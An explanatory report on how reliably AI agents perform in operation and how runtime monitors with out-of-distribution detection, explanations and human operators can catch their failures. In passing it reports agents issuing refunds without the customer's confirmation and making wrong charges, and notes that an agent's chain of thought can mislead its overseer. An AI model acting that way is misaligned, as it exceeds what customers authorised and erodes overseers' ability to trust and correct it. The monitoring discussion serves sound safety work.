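# Reliability of AI Agents in Operation and Runtime Monitoring with Out-of-Distribution Detection

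## What agents, reliability and runtime monitoring are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as databases, web browsers or payment systems. Its reliability is its ability to keep performing as required over time and under the stated operating conditions, which differs from scoring well on a test. A runtime monitor is a component that observes the agent in use and flags or stops suspect behaviour. Many monitors rely on out-of-distribution detection, a group of statistical methods for recognising inputs unlike the data used to train or validate a system.

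The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. Both definitions cover the systems that most need a monitor, those that take several steps and change something in the world along the way.

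### The agent loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that generates text by continuing its input. Software around the model turns some of that text into actions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a pattern that many agents still follow, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. At step *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the list of everything it has observed (*o*) and done (*a*) so far. A policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. Written reasoning counts as a special action that changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation, but it is added to the context and so affects every later step.

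An everyday case comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that simulates customer service. A customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules, which the agent receives as text, allow only one return or one exchange per delivered order. If she can have only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more money. A correct run goes roughly like this:

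1. The agent reads her message. The rules demand an identity check, so it asks for her email address, or her name and postcode.
2. It reads the reply and calls a tool that searches the customer database. The tool returns her user number.
3. It calls another tool to fetch the order. The result lists the items, their prices and the status "delivered", without which no return may go ahead.
4. It looks up the cheaper pet beds and chairs, works out that the exchange would save 41.64 dollars and the return 54.04 dollars, and tells her both sums.
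5. She picks the return. The agent lists the details, including where the money will go (the original payment method or an existing gift card), and waits for an explicit yes.
6. It calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the payment method. The tool sets the order to "return requested", and the agent reads that result and tells her.

Observe, reason, act, read the result, repeat. The full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results on one task is the agent's trajectory.

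Suppose the same shop also has an image classifier that labels photographs of returned goods "damaged" or "intact". The classifier is a single-output model, which produces one label per photograph and handles each photograph independently. It has no tools, so a person or another program must act on the label. In the refund agent, the result of step 2 is part of the input to step 3, and step 6 changes a record and starts a payment. An inspector can check the classifier by comparing a label with its photograph, but to check the agent, she has to decide which parts of a long trajectory to look at. A correct final message does not guarantee that every earlier step was correct.

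### Four characteristics of an agentic system

No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree and grades it by four characteristics.

Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A program that answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than a classifier that sorts the same questions into those two fields. Environmental complexity depends on whether the settings in which the system can succeed span several domains, involve several parties, last a long time or require outside tools. A program that plays every board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances.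 Shavit and colleagues rate rule-based customer-service software as less adaptable than a human representative. The last characteristic, which they call independent execution, is the extent to which the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention or supervision. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than a car that needs a driver throughout. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) uses the more common term, autonomy.

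The shop's image classifier ranks low on all four. The refund agent ranks higher on each, though its goals are modest and its environment consists of one shop's database and an unpredictable customer. The shop can also change the grades separately. For example, requiring an employee to approve each refund reduces the agent's autonomy without making its goals less complex.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, names four very similar characteristics, while Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions, including temporal coherence, meaning logical consistency across memory, context and intent. The choice of list matters little, because the lists help describe systems and are not used to score them. Shavit and colleagues treat agenticness as separate from a system's performance on any given task, yet their definition of independent execution counts only what the system does reliably.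 By that definition, a system that is free to act alone but often makes mistakes has rather little autonomy.

### Reliability and average accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives reliability engineering's definition of reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a set length of time in stated operating conditions. Civil aviation, for example, aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This target is meaningful because engineers have agreed on what counts as a catastrophic failure, what demands the aircraft will face and what conditions it will fly in.

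All three are loosely defined for agents, as Rabanser and colleagues admit. Customers can type anything, so there is no fixed distribution of demands over which to compute a failure rate. The operating conditions drift as the shop's software and data change. Failure is also hard to define. *τ-bench* passes a refund task if the final database matches an annotated answer and the agent's messages contain the required facts. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that issued the refund without waiting for the customer to confirm would also pass. This section therefore uses the looser definition given at its start instead of the probability. In that definition, "failure" means an output, action or finished task that is wrong by a criterion fixed in advance.

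Developers usually publish an agent's average accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes correctly. This is a poor measure of reliability, most obviously because it doesn't show whether the agent behaves consistently when a task is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, and approves it three times and refuses it twice. Suppose two agents both average 60%. Agent A solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 on every run, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on every run. *τ-bench* introduced a measure that distinguishes them, pass^k, which is the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. With eight attempts, agent A still scores 60%, but agent B scores 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. An operator could learn which 40 tasks agent A gets wrong and send those to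 staff, but couldn't do this with agent B, which is equally likely to fail at any task.

Real agents have shown the same gap. In 2024 GPT-4o, then the best model on the benchmark's retail tasks, averaged about 61% on single attempts but under 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Those scores are now dated, but the gap has persisted. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen much faster than their overall measure of reliability. They used two benchmarks with one software set-up for each, so the size of the gap may differ on other benchmarks or set-ups.

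Average scores also count every error alike. Two file-management agents may each get 80% of tasks right, but one sometimes misnames a folder while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. The engineering definition of reliability specifies a period of time and a set of conditions, and a test score from a single run in an unchanging environment accounts for neither.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that measuring reliability separately from accuracy is redundant for an agent with 100% accuracy, because an agent that never errs is also consistent. Below 100%, agents with equal scores can behave very differently. The researchers expect agents to stay below 100% on realistic tasks, as developers keep making the tasks harder.

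### Kinds of unfamiliar input

A test score indicates how reliably an agent handles inputs like those in the test, so its relevance depends on how much the inputs in operation differ from them. Suppose the shop validated its refund agent on last year's customer conversations, which were all in English and never concerned an order of more than twenty items. Those conversations are the reference set. An input is in-distribution if it resembles the reference set and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs. A customer's request to return a delivered water bottle for a refund to her credit card is in-distribution, while a hotel chain's request to return 4,000 bottles from one order is OOD.

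Whether an input is OOD depends on the reference set, so anyone who calls an input OOD has to say which set they mean. A request in Portuguese is OOD relative to the shop's English conversations, but probably ordinary relative to the vast body of text used to train the underlying language model.

Distributions can shift in two ways. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the correct response. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, so P(*x*) is different, but the correct relation between input and response, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, the shop's rules give the Portuguese customer with the delivered bottle the same refund they would give an English speaker. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to new categories or situations that the learned responses do not cover. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the bottle as unsafe and tells owners to destroy it, and a customer who has done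 so asks for her money back. The agent's rules cover cancelling, modifying, returning and exchanging, but she has nothing left to return, so the agent would be wrong to treat her request as an ordinary return. It should pass her to a human employee.

Flehmig and colleagues consider semantic shift more dangerous than covariate shift because it invalidates the rules the system learned, whereas a well-trained system can often cope with covariate shift. They note that much research uses the term OOD only for semantic shift. This report uses it for both, whether the unfamiliar input is a single outlier, like the hotel chain, or one of a long sequence, which engineers call data drift. The two kinds of shift are easy to tell apart for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but harder for an agent that can write any sentence and combine its tools in any order, because nobody has a complete list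 of the responses it has learned.

### What a runtime monitor has to go on

*τ-bench* can grade a refund during testing because an annotator has already recorded the correct final state of the database. No such annotation exists in operation, and Flehmig and colleagues count this among the main reasons why methods that work on curated test sets fail in deployment. A shop's database looks much the same after a wrong refund as after a right one, with an order number, a sum and a status of "return requested". The shop may not learn of the error until a complaint arrives weeks later, if it learns of it at all.

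Tools catch only some of an agent's mistakes. In *τ-bench*, a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error message, but no tool checks whether the customer said yes. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read complete trajectories from 26 airline tasks and look for rule violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type it found across the models they tested.

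A runtime monitor therefore has to infer failure from indirect signs: an unfamiliar input, an odd sequence of tool calls, low confidence from the agent, or reasoning that does not match the action that follows. The monitor may be a short list of rules, a statistical detector or, as Shavit and colleagues propose, a second AI system that reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. A second system as large as the agent's own model can double the computing bill, and an input that makes the agent malfunction may also make the monitor malfunction. Flehmig and colleagues propose a design that gives a human operator a novelty alarm and an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and the operator then decides what to do.

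### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

Most monitors reduce their evidence to a score that is higher for more suspect cases. The shop picks a threshold, and every case that scores above it raises an alarm. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 1,000 refund cases, of which 50 are failures and 950 are harmless.

| Threshold | Failures flagged | Failures missed | Harmless cases flagged | Harmless cases passed | False-alarm rate |
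|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 3 | 285 | 665 | 30% |
| Middle | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| High | 25 | 25 | 19 | 931 | 2% |

A missed failure is a failure that raises no alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. At the middle threshold, it is 95 out of 950. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Rabanser and colleagues write that false alarms reduce users' trust and the agent's usefulness, while missed failures let harmful actions go ahead. They suggest setting the threshold by how critical the task is and how easily someone can reverse the action. For a shop, that would mean more alarms on a large bank transfer than on a change of address.

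The false-alarm rate is the share of non-failures that trigger an alarm, which is different from the share of alarms that are false. At the middle threshold, the monitor raises 135 alarms, of which 95, or about 70%, are false. This percentage rises as failures become rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 cases were failures and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would catch 4 failures and raise about 100 false alarms.

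Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without first choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a monitor's score ranks a random failure (the positive case) above a random harmless case (the negative case). Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect ranking.

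The monitor in the table has an AUROC of about 0.91, calculated by plotting the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate and joining the points with straight lines. Despite this high value, seven in ten of its alarms at the middle threshold are false. AUROC takes no account of how rare failures are, and it includes thresholds no shop would choose in its average. It also depends on what the evaluator counts as a positive case, so a score that ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones very well may have a quite different AUROC for ranking failures above successes.

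## Why agents fail more often in operation than single-output models

Researchers seldom run an agent and a single-output model on the same task, because the two usually do different kinds of work, so there is little direct evidence that agents fail more often. The claim rests mainly on four mechanisms that affect agents more than single-output models: errors accumulate over many steps, an agent's mistakes change the inputs it gets next, repeated runs of the same task proceed differently, and the wording, tools and environment an agent works with keep varying.

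### How errors accumulate

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a six-step refund 94% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would complete the 100-step task about 90% of the time. The shop's image classifier takes one step per photograph, so its failure rate equals its error rate.

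In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the length *H* of the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
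| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a one-step task. The table also shows that an agent with a 50% chance of completing 69 steps is limited to one step if operators require 99% success.

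Real agents violate both assumptions behind the formula. They sometimes notice and repair errors. If an agent repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, its effective success rate per step is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.99, the chance of completing 100 steps is 37% if the agent repairs no errors, 61% if it repairs half, and 90% if it repairs nine in ten.

Errors are also correlated. If an agent misreads 1% of its tasks at the start and gets every step of them wrong, but gets every step of the rest right, its average accuracy per step is 99%, and it still completes 99% of its 100-step tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports a real example of this clustering. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every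 time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The formula *p*ⁿ therefore shows roughly how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but it is a poor way to predict the success rate of any particular agent.

Recovery depends partly on whether the agent can see what went wrong. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined agents that answer questions by searching the web. When one agent did all the work, 13% of its page visits returned a "403 Forbidden" error, but it answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly. When an agent delegated the work to another, accuracy on affected questions was only 52–54%. The delegating agent received the other agent's final report without the error messages, so it had less reason to try a different source. This may explain only part of the gap, because the delegated set-ups also ran into more errors, possibly on different questions.

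### Errors that lead to more errors

In the *p*ⁿ formula, the hundredth step is as likely to succeed as the first. To test this assumption, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a deliberately simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it receives a word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

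The models were told to answer directly, without written reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet by the fifteenth turn, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant success rate of about 95.5% per step would produce the same result, but that is well below the model's near-perfect accuracy on the first step. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

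This decline might come from the longer context or from the mistakes already in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from the length but still did worse after errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their tentative explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

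Under the strict assumptions of *p*ⁿ, self-conditioning would not change the success rate, because the first error already makes the task fail. Self-conditioning does harm when recovery is possible, because the agent becomes less reliable when it has an error to repair.

Reasoning seems to prevent self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering were as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped models that don't reason, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in one turn. GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, while large models answering directly could not get past six. These results come from 2025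 models doing arithmetic, and Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning on three more realistic agent benchmarks.

### Damage that stays in a document

Clearing the context does not help if the error is already in a file. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of damage in a Microsoft Research study, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They collected real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music, and wrote pairs of editing instructions that cancel each other out. For example, one instruction is to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and its partner is to merge them again in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original document, so the researchers could score a model by comparing its final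 document with the original, without an answer key. Software written for each field made the comparison, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg did not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowered it a lot.

Each model carried out ten such pairs in a row, or 20 interactions. Every interaction was a new session, so the model saw only the files it had left behind, not its earlier instructions or replies. The three strongest of the 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost about 25% of the content on average, while all 19 lost an average of 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. The three strongest models have since had successors that may well do better, since the final score within the GPT family rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

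Most of the loss in individual runs was sudden, although the averages fell gradually. A model would return the document nearly intact for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. These large failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Among the three strongest models, between 38% and 55% of runs had at least one such failure by the twentieth interaction. The strongest models mostly altered content, while weaker ones deleted it, and an altered figure is presumably harder for a reader to notice than a missing page.

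Early scores predicted final scores poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions (91.5% and 91.1%), but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. If every pair of edits had preserved the same share of the document as the first pair, both models would have ended near 40%. Longer documents also lowered final scores. GPT-5.4 finished at about 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and at 60% on documents of 10,000.

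Laban and colleagues also provide one of the few comparisons of the same model on the same task with and without an agent's tools. In the main experiment, the models wrote out the edited files directly. In the other version, four GPT models could read files, write files and run code in a ReAct-style loop. All four did worse with tools, by about six percentage points on average, though GPT-5.4 did only about three points worse. The tools made the models process two to five times as much input text, and the models often rewrote whole files instead of using code to make a precise change. The researchers call their agent software basic, and a better design might reverse the result. However, most of the damage occurred even without tools. A single-output model also corrupts documents if someone feeds its output back to it 20 times, which suggests that chaining matters more than tool use.

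### Mistakes that change the next input

If the shop's classifier mislabels a photograph, the mistake doesn't change the next photograph it receives, but a mistake by the refund agent can change its later inputs. If the agent opens the wrong order in step 3, it receives the wrong items and prices, and in step 4 it compares products the customer never mentioned. The customer's request was in-distribution, but the agent's mistake has created a situation that may not appear in the shop's reference set.

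*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses the problem for systems that learn by copying an expert. Such a system trains on the expert's situations, but in use it meets situations that its own actions create. If it makes a mistake with probability ε in the expert's situations, and mistakes have no effect on later inputs, the expected number of mistakes in a task of *T* steps is *T*ε. But if the first mistake takes the system somewhere the expert never went, and it gets every remaining step wrong, then a first mistake at step *t* means up to *T* − *t* + 1 wrong steps. Summing ε(*T* − *t* + 1) over all steps gives about ε*T*²/2, which is within the known bound of *T*²ε.

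With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the simple estimate is 0.1 mistakes per task and the bound is 10. Doubling the task's length doubles the estimate and quadruples the bound.

The bound describes a worst case, in which the system never recovers from a mistake. A refund agent that opens the wrong order may notice that the order contains no water bottle and search again. Today's agents also learn by methods other than imitation. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes of interaction, so that the system also learns from situations it has caused itself. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, has a similar benefit, and Sinha and colleagues suggest it as one reason why reasoning models are less affected by their own earlier errors. Still, training covers only some of the mistakes an agent can make. A monitor that checks only the customer's messages for novelty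 would miss the shift these mistakes cause, because the unfamiliar input comes from the shop's database.

### Runs of the same task that end differently

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, a strong agent called Agent S3, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others.

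In a separate set of three runs per task, the same agent succeeded in 58% of attempts on average. If every task were equally hard for it, it would solve fewer than 1% of tasks ten times in a row. The actual figure is much higher because the agent has mastered some tasks and cannot do others at all. The problem for operators is the 42% of tasks in between, where a successful trial run is little evidence that the next one will succeed.

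Agents can remain unreliable even when developers reduce the randomness in how a model picks its words. They can do this by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next token. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three smaller models at this setting and also removed variation due to how the server groups requests. Two of the models became more reliable, but the third, from the Qwen family, became less reliable. For each model, the number of tasks solved in all three runs was still lower than the number solved in an average single run. Giving the agent the same written plan for every run did not consistently help either.

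Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success helped more. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. All three models improved further when a simulated user explained what was wrong after a failure and they could retry up to five times. Kimi reached 63% this way, compared with 50% when it had the same number of retries but no explanation. Some apparent unreliability thus comes from ambiguous instructions, which the agent interprets differently each time. A shop could not expect gains this large, because both the rewritten tasks and the simulated user's feedback drew on the benchmark's scoring criteria, which have no equivalent in operation.

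### Changes in wording, tools and environment

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports the broadest measurements of how agents respond to such variation. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, taken from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics. The main metrics follow.

| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
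|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
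| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

The consistency score also depends on whether an agent takes the same kinds of action in the same order and whether its costs are stable from run to run. The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety formula also has some of this weakness. It rates severity from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, so an agent that causes serious harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, higher than the 0.975 for an agent that commits minor violations in 10%.

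Outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the task's success rate. It is 0 for a task that succeeds half the time, 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time and 1 for one that always succeeds. A task that always fails also scores 1, because the measure does not depend on whether the repeated result is correct. The version published at ICML 2026 corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated this calculation, so it is the one to use. A small number of runs inflates the score. With five runs, a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure.

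The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and *τ-bench*. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways, changed the names and data formats in the tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was.

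Overall reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, including the newest. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can tackle a task in more ways. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their accuracy had improved more than their reliability.

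Unexpectedly, most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to failing tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning. An agent should treat "End my plan" and "cancel my subscription" as the same request. The newest models were modestly better at this. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice. The desktop study also found sensitivity to the environment. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made purely cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs dropped from 61% to 56%. GPT-5 fell from 45% to 42%, which could be chance, and Kimi stayed the same.

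The trend was better on the other two dimensions. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, though confidence did not always distinguish tasks they got right from those they got wrong.

Several choices in the study limit what it can establish. It ran agents at a temperature of zero, which may make them look more consistent than they are in normal use, where developers often choose a higher setting to raise accuracy. The language model that checked the trajectories for rule violations can make mistakes. Benchmark errors also made agents look more overconfident on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 clean ones, because a faulty answer key had marked some correct solutions wrong.

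### Small reliability gains beside fast-rising time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a human expert takes, not the time the agent spends working. METR fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those rates.

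In the revised table that METR (2026) published in January, the 50% horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The table puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. These estimates have wide margins. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and human experts had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, which changed the values somewhat. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

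An operator will care more about the higher thresholds. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes in the January table. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, the formula *H* = ln *s* / ln *p* would give it an 80% horizon of about 69 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes. The real horizons are probably lower than these calculated ones, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's mixed record on them shows, and the hard ones reduce the success rate even among short tasks.

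METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher reliability levels. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the trends are parallel, the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon but reaches any given length later. Under the constant-rate assumption, the 50% horizon is 69 times the 99% horizon, or about six doublings. That is a delay of about 18 months at a doubling time of 89 days, and more than three years at the 196 days METR gives for the whole period since 2019.

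*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the rise mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Rabanser and colleagues see only small gains in reliability. These findings conflict less than they appear to because they define "reliability" differently. METR measures success on tasks of a given length, while the consistency measure tracks only whether the result repeats, be it success or failure. If a new model raises the success rate on a hard task from 0 to 50%, METR would count this as progress, but outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. If the next model always succeeds, consistency returns to 1. Average consistency can therefore stay the same while accuracy rises, as some tasks move from "never" to "sometimes" and others from "sometimes" to "always".

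The tasks also differ. METR mostly uses software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it reports that agents do worse on messier work and when people judge the result as a whole. The slow progress on repeatability is more relevant evidence for a shop that wants to automate refunds, because its customers will keep sending the same few kinds of request and it needs the same correct answer each time.

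### How far the environment explains the failures

Flehmig and colleagues explain unreliability in operation through four characteristics of agents. In their view, environmental complexity has a direct effect because tests can cover only a small part of what an agent will meet, and limited adaptability prevents the agent from coping with the rest. They hold that goal complexity has no direct effect, since developers establish before deployment that the system can handle its range of tasks. Autonomy, they argue, need not affect the success rate either, though it creates a risk that the agent will pursue its goal in ways people would object to. Since they attribute unreliability mainly to unfamiliar situations, the first layer of their monitoring design is a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

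The researchers' argument explicitly assumes that the agent achieved a perfect reliability score before deployment, that its tools and infrastructure work, that nobody is attacking it, and that the task success rate is the only measure of performance. They concede that complex agents cannot achieve a perfect score in practice, and they assume one to isolate the problems that arise during operation. But assuming a perfect score also excludes every failure the agent would make in familiar situations, which largely guarantees the conclusion.

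Part of the claim is well supported. Rewording a request or changing the look of a desktop lowers some agents' success rates, and METR attributes much of the recent progress to agents adapting to their mistakes. The faults that Flehmig and colleagues exclude from their analysis were a fairly minor problem in tests by Rabanser and colleagues, where most models recovered from failing tools.

The claim about goal complexity is weaker. In the running-total experiment, the dictionary never changed, the plan was given and a single step was easy, yet models failed as the task grew longer. The corrupted documents came from ordinary edits to static files. Flehmig and colleagues could reply that they define goal complexity as the range of tasks a system can perform, and that adequate testing would have exposed any weakness on long tasks. But no finite set of tests can rule out such a weakness. An agent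 that fails 3% of its tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

Autonomy also affects the success rate by changing *r*, the fraction of errors repaired. An employee who approves each refund catches some of the agent's errors, which raises *r*. Without her, the agent makes the same errors, but more of them reach the customer. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction between coding assistants, whose suggestions a person reviews before use, and customer-service agents, whose output is final. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable in customer service. In the desktop experiments, feedback from a simulated user likewise raised the success rate, even though the agent's model stayed the same.

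Environmental complexity and limited adaptability therefore account for one large class of failures, those that follow from something new. The others happen in familiar conditions, where a novelty detector at the input is unlikely to catch them. On the 42% of desktop tasks that Agent S3 solved only sometimes, the instruction and starting screen were the same in all ten attempts, so a detector using only those two inputs would have flagged either every attempt at a task or none.

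## A monitoring design with a novelty alarm, an explanation and a human decision

A novelty detector can miss failures on familiar inputs, and it can also raise an alarm over an unfamiliar input that the agent handles well. Flehmig and colleagues built their design, published in November 2025, around this second problem. Developers want agents to adapt to new situations, and a monitor that halted the agent at every new situation would prevent that. In this design, an alarm therefore only starts a closer look.

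### The two layers

The monitor works in four steps:

1. Every data stream that enters the agent has its own OOD detector. An agent that takes in camera images, sound and text has three.
2. When any detector raises a novelty alarm, the transparency layer starts. One transparency layer serves the whole agent, but its report concentrates on how the agent is handling the stream that set off the alarm.
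3. A human operator receives the alarm, which indicates what is new, together with the report, which describes the agent's response.
4. The operator lets the agent continue, interrupts it or starts a fallback, a simpler and more conservative action or controller.

Flehmig and colleagues leave the choice of methods open. The report might be the agent's chain of thought (the text in which a language model reasons before it acts) or a reading of the network's internal activity. They warn that either can mislead an operator.

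Giving each stream its own detector has two drawbacks. First, false alarms add up. If five detectors each flag 5% of harmless readings, independently of one another, at least one goes off in about 23% of harmless moments (1 − 0.95⁵). Second, separate detectors miss unusual combinations of ordinary readings. Falling pressure is normal while fuel flows through a pipe, and a closed valve is normal when no fuel is flowing, but falling pressure behind a closed valve may mean a leak. Catching such combinations requires a detector that scores the streams together.

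### The hydrogen example

Flehmig and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary agent that watches for leaks while a ship refuels with liquid hydrogen. The agent reads the sensors continuously. If it finds signs of a leak, it can inform an operator and start countermeasures such as ventilation.

One day the pressure sensor produces a pattern that is not in the training data, and the detector on that stream raises an alarm. The transparency layer captures the agent's chain of thought. The operator reads in it that the agent has identified the pattern as a possible precursor to a leak and has already begun a conservative control action. She concludes that the agent is coping with a new situation and lets it continue.

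In this story the monitor makes no difference to safety, because the agent would have done the same without it. The case is harder if the agent is wrong. Suppose it had attributed the odd pattern to a drifting sensor and done nothing, and its reasoning sounded sensible. The operator would have to judge whether the explanation was true. She could not rely on seeing a fire, because hydrogen flames are nearly invisible and give off little smoke, according to an article on industrial hydrogen safety by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. She would need a second instrument, such as a heat sensor, that did not depend on the agent.

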